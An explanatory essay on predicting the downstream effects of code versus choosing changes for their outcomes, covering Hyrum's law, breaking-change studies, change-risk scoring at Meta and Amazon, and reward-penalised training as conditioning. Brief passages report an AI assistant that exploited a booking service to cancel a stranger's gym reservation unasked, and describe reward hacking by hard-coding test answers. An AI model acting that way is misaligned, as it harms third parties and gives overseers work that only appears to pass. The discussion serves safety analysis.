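# Predicting the downstream effects of code versus steering toward outcomes

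## Forecasting and steering: the distinction in one code change

A change to a piece of software can break other programs, alter users' habits, or double the traffic to a server on another continent, and its programmer may never see these effects. A downstream effect is anything that happens because someone releases a piece of code, beyond the values the code returns. A programmer can foresee such an effect without choosing the change in order to produce it. Ethicists and decision theorists have long drawn this distinction, and it now matters in practice for AI safety because AI systems write and test code themselves. Researchers disagree about whether a machine can learn to predict downstream effects without also learning to choose its actions based on those predictions.

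### A bug and three patches

Suppose that a widely used library (code that other programs call instead of doing the work themselves) turns text into calendar dates. A bug makes it accept 29 February 1900, a day that never existed. The library's interface contract, meaning the behaviour guaranteed to callers in its documentation, types or tests, is that valid text gives the right date and anything else gives an error. Thousands of dependants, the programs and people that rely on the library, use it every day. Its maintainer has three candidate patches.

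- Patch A is a minimal fix. It corrects the faulty check and, as a by-product, words one error message differently.
- Patch B makes the same correction and adds a compatibility layer, extra code that keeps the old wording for dependants that read it.
- Patch C makes the same correction and adds a convenient way to store dates, in a format that no other library can read. Users who adopt it will find it hard to leave.

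All three patches satisfy the contract, which doesn't cover how errors are worded or how dates are stored, but their downstream effects differ. Patch A will probably break some program that searches the error text for a particular phrase, because once a system has enough users, someone depends on each of its visible behaviours (Hyrum's law).

### The forecast

A predictive model, or predictor, is anything that gives the probability of an effect if the maintainer makes a given change. It may be the maintainer's own experience, a script that runs the dependants' tests against the patch, or a language model. In symbols its output is

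P(effect | do(c)),

the probability of the effect given that someone makes change c. The "do" comes from causal modelling. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use it for the distribution that results when one sets a variable from outside, in place of whatever normally determines it. With patches the distinction has some bite. Maintainers tend to write compatibility layers when they expect trouble, so past releases that had such a layer may well have broken more programs than releases without one. A predictor that only matched this record would treat the layer as a sign of breakage. The maintainer needs to know what adding the layer would do.

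The expression contains no preference. A maintainer who fears broken programs and a competitor who hopes for them can use the same probability, and even a complete table of such probabilities for A, B and C would not determine which to choose.

Predicting and steering are also graded differently. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, a supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that predictions have roughly one good scoring rule, while steering has a free parameter, the destination. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80 percent chance and earns points equal to the probability announced for whatever then happens. Announcing 80 percent earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average (the supplement prints 0.64, which leaves out the second term). Announcing 100 percent earns 0.8, so this rule rewards exaggeration.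 If the points are instead the natural logarithm of the announced probability, the honest answer of 80 percent averages about −0.50 and an announcement of 99 percent about −0.93, while 100 percent risks an infinite penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, forecasters with the same information should move closer together as they improve, but two maintainers who get better at reaching their own goals have no such reason to ship the same patch.

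### The choice

A selection rule is a procedure for picking one change from the candidates. The rule "take the smallest patch that passes the tests" picks A without a forecast of what happens to dependants. "Take the patch that breaks the fewest programs" and "take the patch that keeps the most users from leaving" both require a forecast.

Steering means choosing an action because of the outcome one expects from it. A reader cannot tell from a patch alone whether the maintainer who shipped it was steering. One maintainer ships patch C because a user requested compact storage and the project's policy is to grant reasonable requests. Another ships the same code because it will trap users, though both may be equally able to foresee that effect.

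Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions influenced the world differently. This gives a test for distinguishing the two maintainers, which is whether each would still choose patch C if its effect changed. Suppose a rival library adds support for the new storage format, so that patch C no longer locks users in, and both maintainers know this. The maintainer who was steering toward captive users loses the reason for C, while the one who was answering a request still ships it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

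The thermostat is a harder case. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would go on switching it as before, so by this test it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way, because the trained system is frozen while the training process adapts. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends on whether the process that created it is included. An AI coding system that has never considered the consequences of its code could still have been produced by a process that selected it for them.

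### Planning in four steps

Outcome-directed planning is steering through a sequence of actions, each chosen for its contribution to a later state. A maintainer might release patch C now, wait until most dependants have stored years of data in the new format, remove the function that exports it, and then start charging. Releasing C brings in no money by itself; the maintainer does it to prepare for charging later. One way to find such a plan is to start from the desired event and repeatedly ask what would bring it about, until the answer is something one can do today.

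The general pattern has four steps:

1. Generate plans.
2. Predict the consequences of each plan.
3. Evaluate those consequences.
4. Execute the plan whose expected consequences come out best.

Only step 2 is forecasting. A system that performs only that step, on patches someone else has written, produces a list of probabilities. The preference enters at step 3 and can be replaced without changing the forecast. Given the same predictions, an evaluation that counts broken programs may rank B first, and one that counts captive users may rank C first. Step 1 matters too, because no evaluation could have selected the private storage format if no one had thought of it. In a working planner the steps overlap, since the planner already uses guesses about consequences to decide which plans are worth generating.

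### "Consequentialist" in AI and in ethics

Writers on AI often call this kind of choosing "consequentialist", in a sense that has nothing to do with morality. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as selecting a policy because one forecasts that it will lead to a preferred outcome. A chess program that searches far ahead is a consequentialist by this definition, within the narrow domain of the game. It chooses each move based on the positions that the move and the likely replies lead to.

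The entry treats what it calls pseudoconsequentialism as a separate case. A program that has learned to play the video game Pong may have no internal model of what happens when the paddle moves, and may just repeat the behaviour that won before. Its moves look as if it chose them for their results until the game changes. This is similar to the point about the thermostat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes the theory's central claim as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. Most consequentialists offer this as a criterion of rightness, not as a procedure for making decisions. Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgment. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of investing, where total return is the criterion of a good investment, but buying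 an index fund may still be the best way to decide. Similarly, a maintainer could believe that the right patch is the one that does the most good overall, and still always ship the smallest fix that passes the tests because she trusts that habit more than her own estimates. She is a consequentialist in ethics but does not choose patches by predicting their effects, whereas the chess program chooses moves that way without holding any ethical theory.

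Moral philosophers also distinguish what a person foresees from what she intends. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Carol notices that some meat is rotten but feeds it to her children anyway because she does not want to buy more. She hopes it will not make them sick, but it does. Her act is wrong if foreseen or foreseeable consequences determine wrongness, but not if only intended ones do. A maintainer who ships patch A knowing that some programs will fail is in a similar position. If the maintainer was not steering toward those failures, the choice did not depend on producing them, but the maintainer may still be at fault for giving the foreseen harm too little weight.

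### How developers train a language model

The AI systems that write code are mostly language models, and developers train them in two main stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls pre-training and post-training. In pre-training the model processes an enormous quantity of text, including code, and at each position gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so this stage rewards forecasts, under the logarithmic rule described above. In post-training, developers usually fine-tune the model on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning: the model generates a whole answer, a scorer returns a number, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*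 (2025) gives both objectives. With x for the prompt, y for the answer and r for the reward, the later one is to maximize

E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from the model,

where the whole sequence receives a single reward.

The number can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes rewarding solutions that pass unit tests as a common choice for code. Unit tests are small programs that check whether a function behaves as its author expects. Science News reported in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, scored code with test cases from programming competitions when it trained its model R1-Zero. These tests cover something like the interface contract, so patches A, B and C would all pass and earn the same reward.

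Reinforcement learning can train a model to forecast without rewarding any effect on the world. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), the model receives a program and its input and predicts what the program will print, scoring +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Knowing that a model was trained with reinforcement learning therefore reveals little about whether it was trained to forecast or to steer. What the score measures matters, as does the optimization pressure, which is how strongly training, search or deployment favours actions that score well. Under enough pressure, a model may turn to reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the scorer's designers did not intend. For instance, it may write a patch that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers without fixing the bug.

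### Does programming need more than the forecast?

The example raises two questions. Can someone program competently with only the forecast and a modest selection rule, or must a good programmer choose changes for their distant effects? And does optimization pressure tend to turn a system with a rich forecast into an outcome-directed planner?

In Australia in 2026, a man asked his AI assistant whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. According to press reports recounted by Lu and Bengio (2026) in *AI Safety*, the assistant found that the booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested the weakness by removing the person at the head of the queue. This moved the man up to third. He had not asked it to remove anyone and told it to undo the cancellation, but it could not. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine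 autonomy* (2026) describes a general pattern in this and more serious cases, in which people set the objective and the agents improvised the means. These press accounts do not establish what computation led to the cancellation, but the case shows what can go wrong when a system selects means by their contribution to a goal. The assistant could instead have warned its user that the service would accept a stranger's cancellation.

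Lu and Bengio describe a software system that would use a forecast in this way. A scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a model, gives it tools and acts on its answers, proposes to deploy a patch. A separate predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or open another security hole. Thresholds that people set in advance then determine whether the patch is deployed. The whole system responds to predicted consequences, but the predictor, which has the most information about them, does not make the choice. Whether its warnings help has to be tested. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), giving predictions a larger role in an agent's decisions did not steadily improve its safety.

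Any such arrangement also assumes that the predictor will not start steering. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think that developers can prevent this with consequence-invariant training, in which no signal favours a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. Such a predictor could forecast even the effects of its own answers without choosing the answers for those effects. The If Anyone Builds It supplement is much less hopeful. It argues that good prediction itself requires planning, such as designing experiments and deciding which lines of thought to pursue, and that real AI systems do not have cleanly separate modules for predicting and steering.

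## What must be foreseen beyond the interface contract

Patch A would probably break programs because of Hyrum's law, which Titus Winters named after Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google. Wright spent years improving the company's core C++ libraries and found that small changes there could cause failures in seemingly unrelated systems. He concluded that, with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever the contract specifies. If he is right, a maintainer who wants to know what a patch will do has to foresee much more than whether it satisfies the contract.

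### How the implementation becomes the interface

Changing an implementation can break users' expectations even when the interface stays the same. Programmers often compare an interface to a car's steering wheel and pedals, and the implementation to its engine. Some drivers change gear by the sound of the engine, so a quieter one will throw them off even if the pedals work as before. With enough users, every property of the implementation matters to someone, so the implementation becomes the interface and any change to it violates someone's expectations.

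Suppose a function in the date library happens to list a country's public holidays from January to December, although its documentation promises only a list. A payroll program that relies on this order will work until the maintainer writes a faster version that returns them in a different order. Programs can also depend on timing. If a patch makes reading a date take ten times longer, the values are still correct, but a web page that reads thousands of dates may stop loading.

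Programs also search text other than error messages. *I depended on you and you broke me* (Venturini, Cogo and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. A package called terser, which rewrites JavaScript code, began to put an extra pair of parentheses around some functions in its output. The code still did the same thing, but another package's tests failed because they searched the output for the old text without the parentheses.

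Default values are the settings a function uses when its caller supplies none. *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries* (Montandon, Silva and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library. Its maintainers changed one default of a common classifier between versions 0.21 and 0.22. Montandon and colleagues ran the same short script under both versions to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Accuracy was 0.05 with the old default, about what guessing would achieve, and 0.82 with the new one. Neither version gave an error. The change was an improvement here, but anyone who had built on the old result would get a different one without having changed their own code.

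Dependent code can also come to rely on bugs. Suppose an old program uses the date library to store each date as the number of days since the start of 1900, and the library wrongly counts 29 February 1900, a day that never existed. Once the library stops accepting that day, every later date the program reads back may be off by one day.

The law depends heavily on the number of users. If each dependant has a chance p of relying on some behaviour, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n dependants relies on it is

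1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each dependant independently has a one in 10,000 chance of relying on a particular behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 1 percent for a library with 100 dependants and 95 percent for a library with 30,000. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, a review of 97 studies, report that individual versions of the most popular Java libraries have more than 30,000 dependants. Real dependants are not independent, because they copy code from one another, but the calculation shows why a behaviour that almost nobody relies on can still be unsafe to change.

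### How often dependants break

A breaking change makes existing code that depends on it fail. Researchers distinguish syntactic breaks, such as removing or renaming a function, from behavioural ones, where the old call still looks valid but does something different.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem*, randomly sampled 381 npm projects from about 36,000 with more than 50 stars on GitHub. They searched the projects' histories for changes that maintainers had marked as breaking, and studied 1,519 of them closely. According to the review by Chen and colleagues, 1,034 of these (68.1 percent) were behavioural, and the next largest group, removals, made up 13.9 percent. A tool that compared only the names and types in the old and new versions would therefore miss most of these breaking changes.

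This is weaker support for Hyrum's law than it may seem. A behavioural change can violate the documentation, in which case the dependants were relying on documented behaviour, not on an accident of the implementation. The sample also includes only breaks that maintainers announced, so it shows the kinds of breakage they knew about and had successfully predicted.

Montandon and colleagues searched the documentation of three Python libraries for changes in default values and found 93, of which 77 were in scikit-learn. They then checked what share of public programs relied on a changed default. It was 35 percent for scikit-learn, based on 194,099 notebooks (documents that mix code with its results), 21 percent for the data-analysis library Pandas, and only about 0.1 percent for the numerical library NumPy. These are shares of vulnerable programs, not of observed failures. A notebook counts even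 if its author never upgrades or the new default barely alters the result. But Montandon and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 14 percent of public notebooks declare which packages they need, so many will run with whatever version is installed.

Maintainers can announce such changes in advance. The release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* describe a new setting that controls which of two formats certain functions return. The old format is still the default, but the maintainers plan to change the default in a few releases, so users can try the new format before then.

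*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) seems to suggest the opposite. It compared successive versions of 5,604 Go libraries and found 363,428 breaking changes, 96.9 percent of which affected nothing that any dependant in the study used.

This is compatible with Hyrum's law, which says only that somebody will depend on each observable behaviour once an interface has enough users. Most parts of most libraries have very few. In Maven, the main repository of Java packages, 87 percent of the average library's public methods are not used by any other library, according to the review by Chen and colleagues. Li and colleagues also looked only for changes to names, types and fixed values, not for changes to ordering, timing or error text. They could see only dependants whose code was public on GitHub with more than five stars, so a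 bank's internal program might have relied on one of the removed functions without appearing in the data.

Li and colleagues estimate that the remaining 3.1 percent of changes may affect a third of the dependants exposed to a breaking upgrade whose version number marked it as safe. There were 151,589 of these dependants, counting each version of a program separately. One reason for the wide reach is that some changes affect everyone who uses a feature. In Go, a library can define a list of methods that other people's code must supply to work with it. If the maintainer adds a method to the list, code written for the old list no longer meets the requirement. Such additions made up 8.4 percent of the breaking changes but reached 45 percent of the affected dependants. So although most breaking changes hurt nobody, a dependant can't safely assume that an upgrade containing them is harmless.

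All these studies count only broken or vulnerable programs, so they leave out changed habits and extra load on other systems, which are also downstream effects.

### Breaks that maintainers do not expect

It is difficult to measure how often maintainers fail to foresee a breaking change. The review by Chen and colleagues sorts the reasons for breaking changes into five categories, of which accidental breaks and bug fixes make up the smallest. But the shares come from asking maintainers or reading their messages, and maintainers cannot give a reason for a break they do not know about.

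Brito, Xavier and colleagues (2018), in *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs*, came closer to observing the forecasts themselves. They monitored 400 popular Java libraries for 116 days and emailed developers soon after a tool flagged a possibly breaking change. Of the 151 changes with a verdict, developers said that 92 (61 percent) would not affect dependants. Ten developers explained that the change was in a branch for tests or experiments, which is a good reason. But 21 said that the code was internal, though technically public, and that they did not expect anyone else to use it.

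Chen and colleagues report that nearly 5 percent of dependants in Maven use code marked as internal. When these dependants upgrade, 20.6 percent of the updates break them, compared with 11.6 percent of updates overall.

Experts also misjudge technical rules. Suppose the maintainer of a Java method changes its return type from "Collection" to "List", which is a kind of collection. Programs that use the method will work if they are recompiled. Programs compiled before the change will crash, because they look up the method by its name and exact return type and no longer find it. In a survey that the review describes, only 27 percent of developers recognized that this change breaks already compiled programs. The effect follows entirely from published rules, so predicting it doesn't require guessing at users' habits.

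Studies give conflicting figures for how often maintainers document breaking changes. Kong and colleagues found that maintainers had documented 95.4 percent of the breaking changes that tests detected, but the researchers ran those tests on changes already marked as breaking, so they could not find breaks in unmarked changes. Mostafa and colleagues looked directly for behavioural incompatibilities in Java libraries and found that only 27.7 percent were documented. The lower figure is probably closer to what developers who depend on a library face, though maintainers may have foreseen some breaks without documenting them.

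Version numbers contain a forecast too. Under semantic versioning, a common convention, a maintainer raises the first number of a version when the release may break dependants, and only the later numbers when it should not. In the Go study, 28.6 percent of the supposedly safe upgrades contained a breaking change. Chen and colleagues report that the figure for Maven fell from 67.7 percent in 2005 to 16.0 percent in 2018. These figures don't measure how well maintainers foresee breaking changes, because some maintainers break the convention knowingly. The developers of gin, a popular Go framework, listed breaking changes in the release notes of an upgrade whose number indicated that there were none.

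### Learning by running the change

Nobody can deduce the effects of a patch from the patch alone, so engineers run it and see what happens. A library's maintainer can install the new version in programs that depend on the library and run those programs' tests. If a test passes with the old version and fails with the new one, the patch has broken something that the program's author thought worth testing.

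Venturini and colleagues applied this method to past releases of 384 randomly sampled npm packages. They reconstructed the libraries that each release would have used at the time and ran the package's tests whenever one of those libraries had changed. They found that 11.7 percent of the packages had at some point been broken by an upgrade that should have been safe. When a library's maintainers released a fix, they took a median of seven days.

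The method requires dependants to have tests. Venturini and colleagues started from nearly one million npm packages with dependencies, but only about half had a real test script. The method also cannot cover private programs. Even where tests exist, they can miss breaking changes. Kong and colleagues found that regression tests, which check that software still does what it did before, missed 19 percent of those that maintainers had documented.

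Some effects of a change do not exist yet when the maintainer runs the tests. In November 2015 a package called ember-cli-qunit changed the type of object one of its functions returned, and nothing broke. Almost three years later another package, broccoli-plugin, began to check its inputs more strictly and rejected objects of that type. Programs that used both packages stopped installing. No test in 2015 could have shown this failure, because it required code that someone else had not yet written. A maintainer could at most have predicted that returning an unusual type of object might cause problems one day.

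Companies that run their own software can also release a change in stages. In a canary release, engineers first give the new version to a small share of servers or users and compare error rates with the rest. If nothing looks wrong, they widen the release. Otherwise, they go back to the old version. They rely on telemetry, the measurements that running software sends to its makers, such as how often a function fails or how long it takes.

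If the engineers choose the first users at random, the comparison estimates P(effect | do(c)) directly, without the bias that affects the record of past compatibility layers. But a small canary release tends to miss the rare dependencies that become almost certain among a large number of users. By the formula for Hyrum's law, if a fault affects one user in 10,000 and the first stage reaches 5,000 users, the chance that any of them encounters it is only about 39 percent. The same fault would affect about 500 people in a full release to five million users.

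Telemetry can also improve a forecast made before the change. Chen and colleagues report that popular methods in Maven break about as often as rarely used ones, perhaps because maintainers do not know which methods people use. A company that records every call to its own service has this information, but the maintainer of a downloaded library usually has to infer it from public code.

Much of the apparent foresight in good engineering is therefore small-scale observation. Engineers see an effect in some programs or for some users and predict it for the others. How much they must still predict depends on the effect. A crash shows up within minutes of a canary release. The lock-in from patch C would not show up at all, since users would be content with the new storage format until they tried to leave, perhaps years later. The same is true of users' habits, which some engineers shape on purpose.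 Unlike forecasting, observation also requires someone to experience the harm before engineers can measure it.

### Scoring changes for the risk of an incident

Large companies make too many code changes to study each one closely, so some train models to predict which changes will cause trouble. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali et al., 2024) describes a model at Meta that estimates the chance that a change will cause a severe incident, such as a failure of a product's core functions. Experts at Meta trace each incident to its cause, so the training data link incidents to specific changes more reliably than the data in most studies, where researchers have to guess the link from later bug fixes.

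The version in use at the time was a logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. The features include

- how much of a file the change alters, and how many files it touches,
- whether earlier changes to the same file or folder caused an incident,
- whether the code belongs to a critical service, and how complex it is,
- how many changes the author has made before.

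The formula does not use the code itself as an input. A change that only adds a comment cannot cause an incident, but it may get a high score because the file it changes has a bad history.

Abreu and colleagues compared this formula with language models that were given the change's title, the author's test plan and the altered code. They fine-tuned these models on past changes, each followed by a 1 if it had caused an incident and a 0 if it had not. A new change's risk score was the probability the model assigned to "1". The test data contained 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents. The table gives the percentage of those incidents that each method would have caught by blocking the riskiest changes.

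| Method | Blocking 5% | Blocking 10% | Blocking 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Logistic regression | 18.7 | 27.9 | 84.6 |
| Language model without fine-tuning on incidents | 12.1 | 22.6 | 75.7 |
| Same model, fine-tuned on incidents | 26.2 | 42.3 | 88.5 |

Even the best model raises mostly false alarms. Blocking the riskiest 10 percent of changes stops about 18,100 to catch 129 that cause incidents, or one in 140. The rate among all changes is about one in 590, so the forecast is informative, but an engineer whose change is blocked can be fairly confident that it is harmless. The results also suggest that broad knowledge of code is not enough to predict incidents. Before Abreu and colleagues trained the language model on actual incidents, it did worse than a formula with about a dozen features.

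These scores measure how often similar changes have led to incidents, which is not exactly the P(effect | do(c)) that a maintainer wants. The regression includes the author's experience, so the same patch can get a different score when someone else submits it, even though the code would do the same thing. The scores are good enough for deciding where to look, but not for predicting what will go wrong.

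Meta first used the scores during code freezes, periods such as the days around Black Friday when the company had previously allowed hardly any changes. The scores let Meta block only the riskier ones. An engineer whose change is over the threshold can modify it to reduce the risk, ask a manager for an exception, or wait until the freeze ends. Waiting may not prevent an incident, but more engineers will be available to fix it. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a similar shift away from code freezes at a large, unnamed technology company.

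By 2026 about 20 features at Meta used the score, as Adams, Banga and colleagues report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026). One is RADAR, which reviews changes automatically because AI tools now help engineers write more code than their colleagues can read. By default, only the safest 5 percent of human-written changes by risk score qualify. The limit is 20 percent for AI-generated changes, or 50 percent if they come from an approved source with a good record. A change must also pass other automatic checks, including a review by a language model. A source needs 60 days without a production incident, so identical edits from two sources may get different treatment.

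RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and these caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes. RADAR selects changes that it predicts are safe, which would have caused fewer incidents under any reviewer, so the lower rate does not mean its review is fifty times better than a person's. Adams and colleagues also mention that each organization within Meta can set its own threshold according to how much risk it will accept.

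In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), from Amazon's Prime Video, a language model extracts features from each change and a predictive model uses them to estimate the risk. On data from 2024, this approach reached a precision of 0.926 (the share of flagged changes that really were risky) and a recall of 0.788 (the share of risky changes that it flagged). Asking language models to classify the changes directly worked less well. Including counts of added and deleted lines made the predictions worse, although Meta's formula uses a measure of size.

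The precision looks far better than Meta's, but precision depends on how common risky changes are in the test data. If half of the test changes were risky, a model equally good at telling risky from safe changes would have a precision of only about 2 percent at Meta's rate of one incident in 590 changes. A company that wants to use such a model needs to know its own incident rate as well as the published score.

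### Language models and behavioural breaks

A language model could in principle do better than a risk score by working out what a change does. The model mentioned earlier, which learned to predict a program's printed output, can do part of this. To foresee downstream effects, a model also has to know who uses the output and how.

In *Who Broke Me?*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 100 real cases in which a library upgrade had changed behaviour and broken a Python or JavaScript project, and asked them to repair the project. In one case, a chat program that organizes polls about coffee shops called a function from the library lodash to pick three random items. After the upgrade, the function ignored the number three and returned a single item. The program did not crash at that point but stored an empty list of coffee shops. Six tests then failed, and none of the failure messages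 mentioned lodash.

The agents could inspect the installed library, but in most runs they did not consult any information about the upgrade. In most failed repairs, they never identified the function responsible. Finding it by reading alone would have been hard, since the median diff between the two library versions was about 116,000 lines long.

The researchers then ran the failing test with both versions of the library, recorded every call into it, and looked for calls that returned different values. They gave the agents the most suspicious call and the relevant parts of the list of differences. This raised the average success rate by up to 17 percent compared with agents without this help, and reduced the number of steps per successful repair by up to 27 percent. The researchers used two inexpensive models because one upgrade may break many projects and each repair costs money, so the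 results do not measure what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

Repair is also a different task from prediction. An agent repairing a project starts with a failing test and has to find the cause, while a maintainer considering a patch knows the cause and has to find out which tests would fail in which of thousands of projects. Chen and colleagues' method for helping the agents would also work for the maintainer, but only after someone had decided which projects were worth running.

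## How a forecast becomes a choice

Suppose the maintainer of the date library has run the dependants worth running and now has a forecast for each of the three patches. A language model will write the fix, and the maintainer knows from repeated requests how often it produces each patch when the request doesn't mention downstream effects. The numbers are invented.

| Patch | Chance that the model writes it | Chance that no dependant breaks | Chance that usage rises |
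|---|---|---|---|
| A, minimal fix | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B, compatibility layer | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| C, private storage format | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A patch's prior, p(c), is the chance that the model writes it. The other two columns are forecasts of the form P(effect | do(c)). The selection rule can change while all these numbers stay fixed.

### Six selection rules

The maintainer could use the table in at least six ways:

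- Report only: show the forecasts to a person, who chooses.
- Accept anything that meets the contract: ship the first patch that passes the tests.
- Veto: ship the first patch whose chance of breaking nothing is at least 0.95.
- Maximize expected value: put a number on each outcome and ship the patch with the best average.
- Condition on a good result: ship each patch as often as it would turn up among releases that went well.
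- Best-of-n: have the model write n patches and keep the one with the best forecast.

Under "report only", the outcome depends on the person. The next table shows the results of the other rules in percent, with rising usage counted as the good result.

| Rule | A ships | B ships | C ships | Some dependant breaks | Usage rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that meets the contract | 70 | 25 | 5 | 15 | 34 |
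| Veto below 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 3 | 35 |
| Maximize the chance of rising usage | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Condition on rising usage | 62 | 26 | 12 | 14 | 37 |
| Same, with the likelihood to the fifth power | 9 | 7 | 84 | 10 | 73 |
| Best of 4 by usage | 24 | 57 | 19 | 8 | 42 |
| Best of 36 by usage | 0 | 16 | 84 | 9 | 73 |

All three patches pass the tests, so accepting any patch that meets the contract just reproduces the prior. The veto uses the forecast only to check whether a number is above or below the threshold. It rejects A, which is the smallest fix, and C.

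To compare the options by expected value, suppose a rise in usage adds one point and a broken dependant subtracts L points. Then A is worth 0.30 − 0.20L, B is worth 0.35 − 0.03L and C is worth 0.80 − 0.10L. C is the best choice if L is below about 6.4, and B is the best choice if L is above that. A is never the best choice, because B is more likely to raise usage and less likely to break a dependant. The model still writes A most of the time, perhaps because A takes the least work, and a maintainer who also took effort into account might choose A too.

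Selecting for usage also lowers the chance of breakage, from 15 percent to about 10, because C is less likely than A to break anything. A team that monitored only breakage would think its new rule was making releases safer, and would not notice that more and more users were storing their dates in a format they could not take elsewhere.

### Conditioning on a good result

Conditioning is the least familiar of these rules, and it is easiest to see by counting. Suppose the model writes 10,000 patches, and for each one a simulator draws a future from the forecast. About 7,000 patches are A, and usage rises in 2,100 of their futures. The 2,500 copies of B produce 875 such futures, and the 500 copies of C produce 400. If the maintainer throws away every patch whose simulated future was disappointing, 3,375 remain, of which 62 percent are A, 26 percent B and 12 percent C. This is Bayes' rule:

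p(c | good) = p(c) × P(good | c) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(c) × P(good | c) over all the patches, here 0.3375. Since Z is the same for every patch, p(c | good) is proportional to p(c) × P(good | c).

Conditioning is a soft form of steering. A maintainer who picks at random from the surviving patches never ranks them, and A still ships most often, but C's share has more than doubled because of its expected effect on usage. If C's chance of raising usage fell to 0.30, its share would drop back to about 5 percent.

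The maintainer can make the selection stricter by keeping a patch only if usage rises in each of five separately simulated futures. A patch's chance of being kept is P(good | c) to the fifth power, which is 0.0024 for A, 0.0053 for B and 0.33 for C. The maintainer then keeps only about 194 of the 10,000 patches, and 164 of them, or 84 percent, are C. With ten futures, C's share rises to 99.8 percent. The model's prior and the forecast do not change.

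The choice depends as much on which result counts as good as on the exponent. If the maintainer conditions on no dependant breaking, the shares are 66 percent A, 29 percent B and 5 percent C. With an exponent of ten, they become 27, 67 and 6 percent, so a high exponent now favours B instead of C.

Bayes' rule uses the ordinary conditional probability P(good | c), but the maintainer's table contains P(effect | do(c)). *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) notes that the two coincide when the predictor sees the full state and nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome. The misleading record of past compatibility layers fails this condition. Suppose that only 75 percent of past releases with such a layer broke nothing. Conditioning a model that learned from this record on "nothing broke" would lower its chance of writing B from 25 percent to 24, although B is the safest patch.

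### The same rule as reward with a penalty

Reinforcement learning looks quite different from conditioning, since it maximizes a reward. Developers who apply it to language models, however, usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p gives the original chances of each patch and q the new ones, it is

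KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(c) ln( q(c) / p(c) ),

which is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. The developer then looks for the q that maximizes

J(q) = E_q[r(c)] − β × KL(q ‖ p),

the average reward minus β times the departure. A large β keeps the system close to its old habits.

The solution has a simple form. Define

q*(c) = p(c) × exp(r(c)/β) / Z,

with Z now chosen so that the chances add up to one. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything into one logarithm gives

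J(q) = β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*).

The first part doesn't depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique best choice. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof.

Now let the reward be the logarithm of the forecast, r(c) = ln P(good | c). Then exp(r(c)/β) is P(good | c) to the power 1/β, and

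q*(c) is proportional to p(c) × P(good | c)^(1/β).

With β = 1 this is exactly conditioning, and with β = 0.2 it is the fifth-power rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) concluded that, in general, maximizing a reward under this penalty updates the original model on evidence, and the reward determines how strong that evidence is. Training can build the result into the model, which then often writes C without anyone filtering its patches.

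The three-patch example confirms the algebra. With β = 1, the mixture of 62, 26 and 12 percent gives J = −1.09, compared with −1.12 for leaving the model alone. Always shipping C gives −3.22 because of the large penalty for abandoning the prior. With β = 0.2, always shipping C gives −0.82, nearly as good as the best mixture's −0.79.

The exponent 1/β therefore measures optimization pressure, but only relative to a particular prior and reward. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β, so exponents aren't comparable between systems that score patches on different scales. The factor is a power of P(good | c) only if the reward is the logarithm of that probability. If a developer instead gives one point whenever usage rises, the factor is exp(P(good | c)/β). C still becomes the dominant choice as β falls, but its probability rises differently (37 percent at β = 0.2 and 87 percent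 at β = 0.1).

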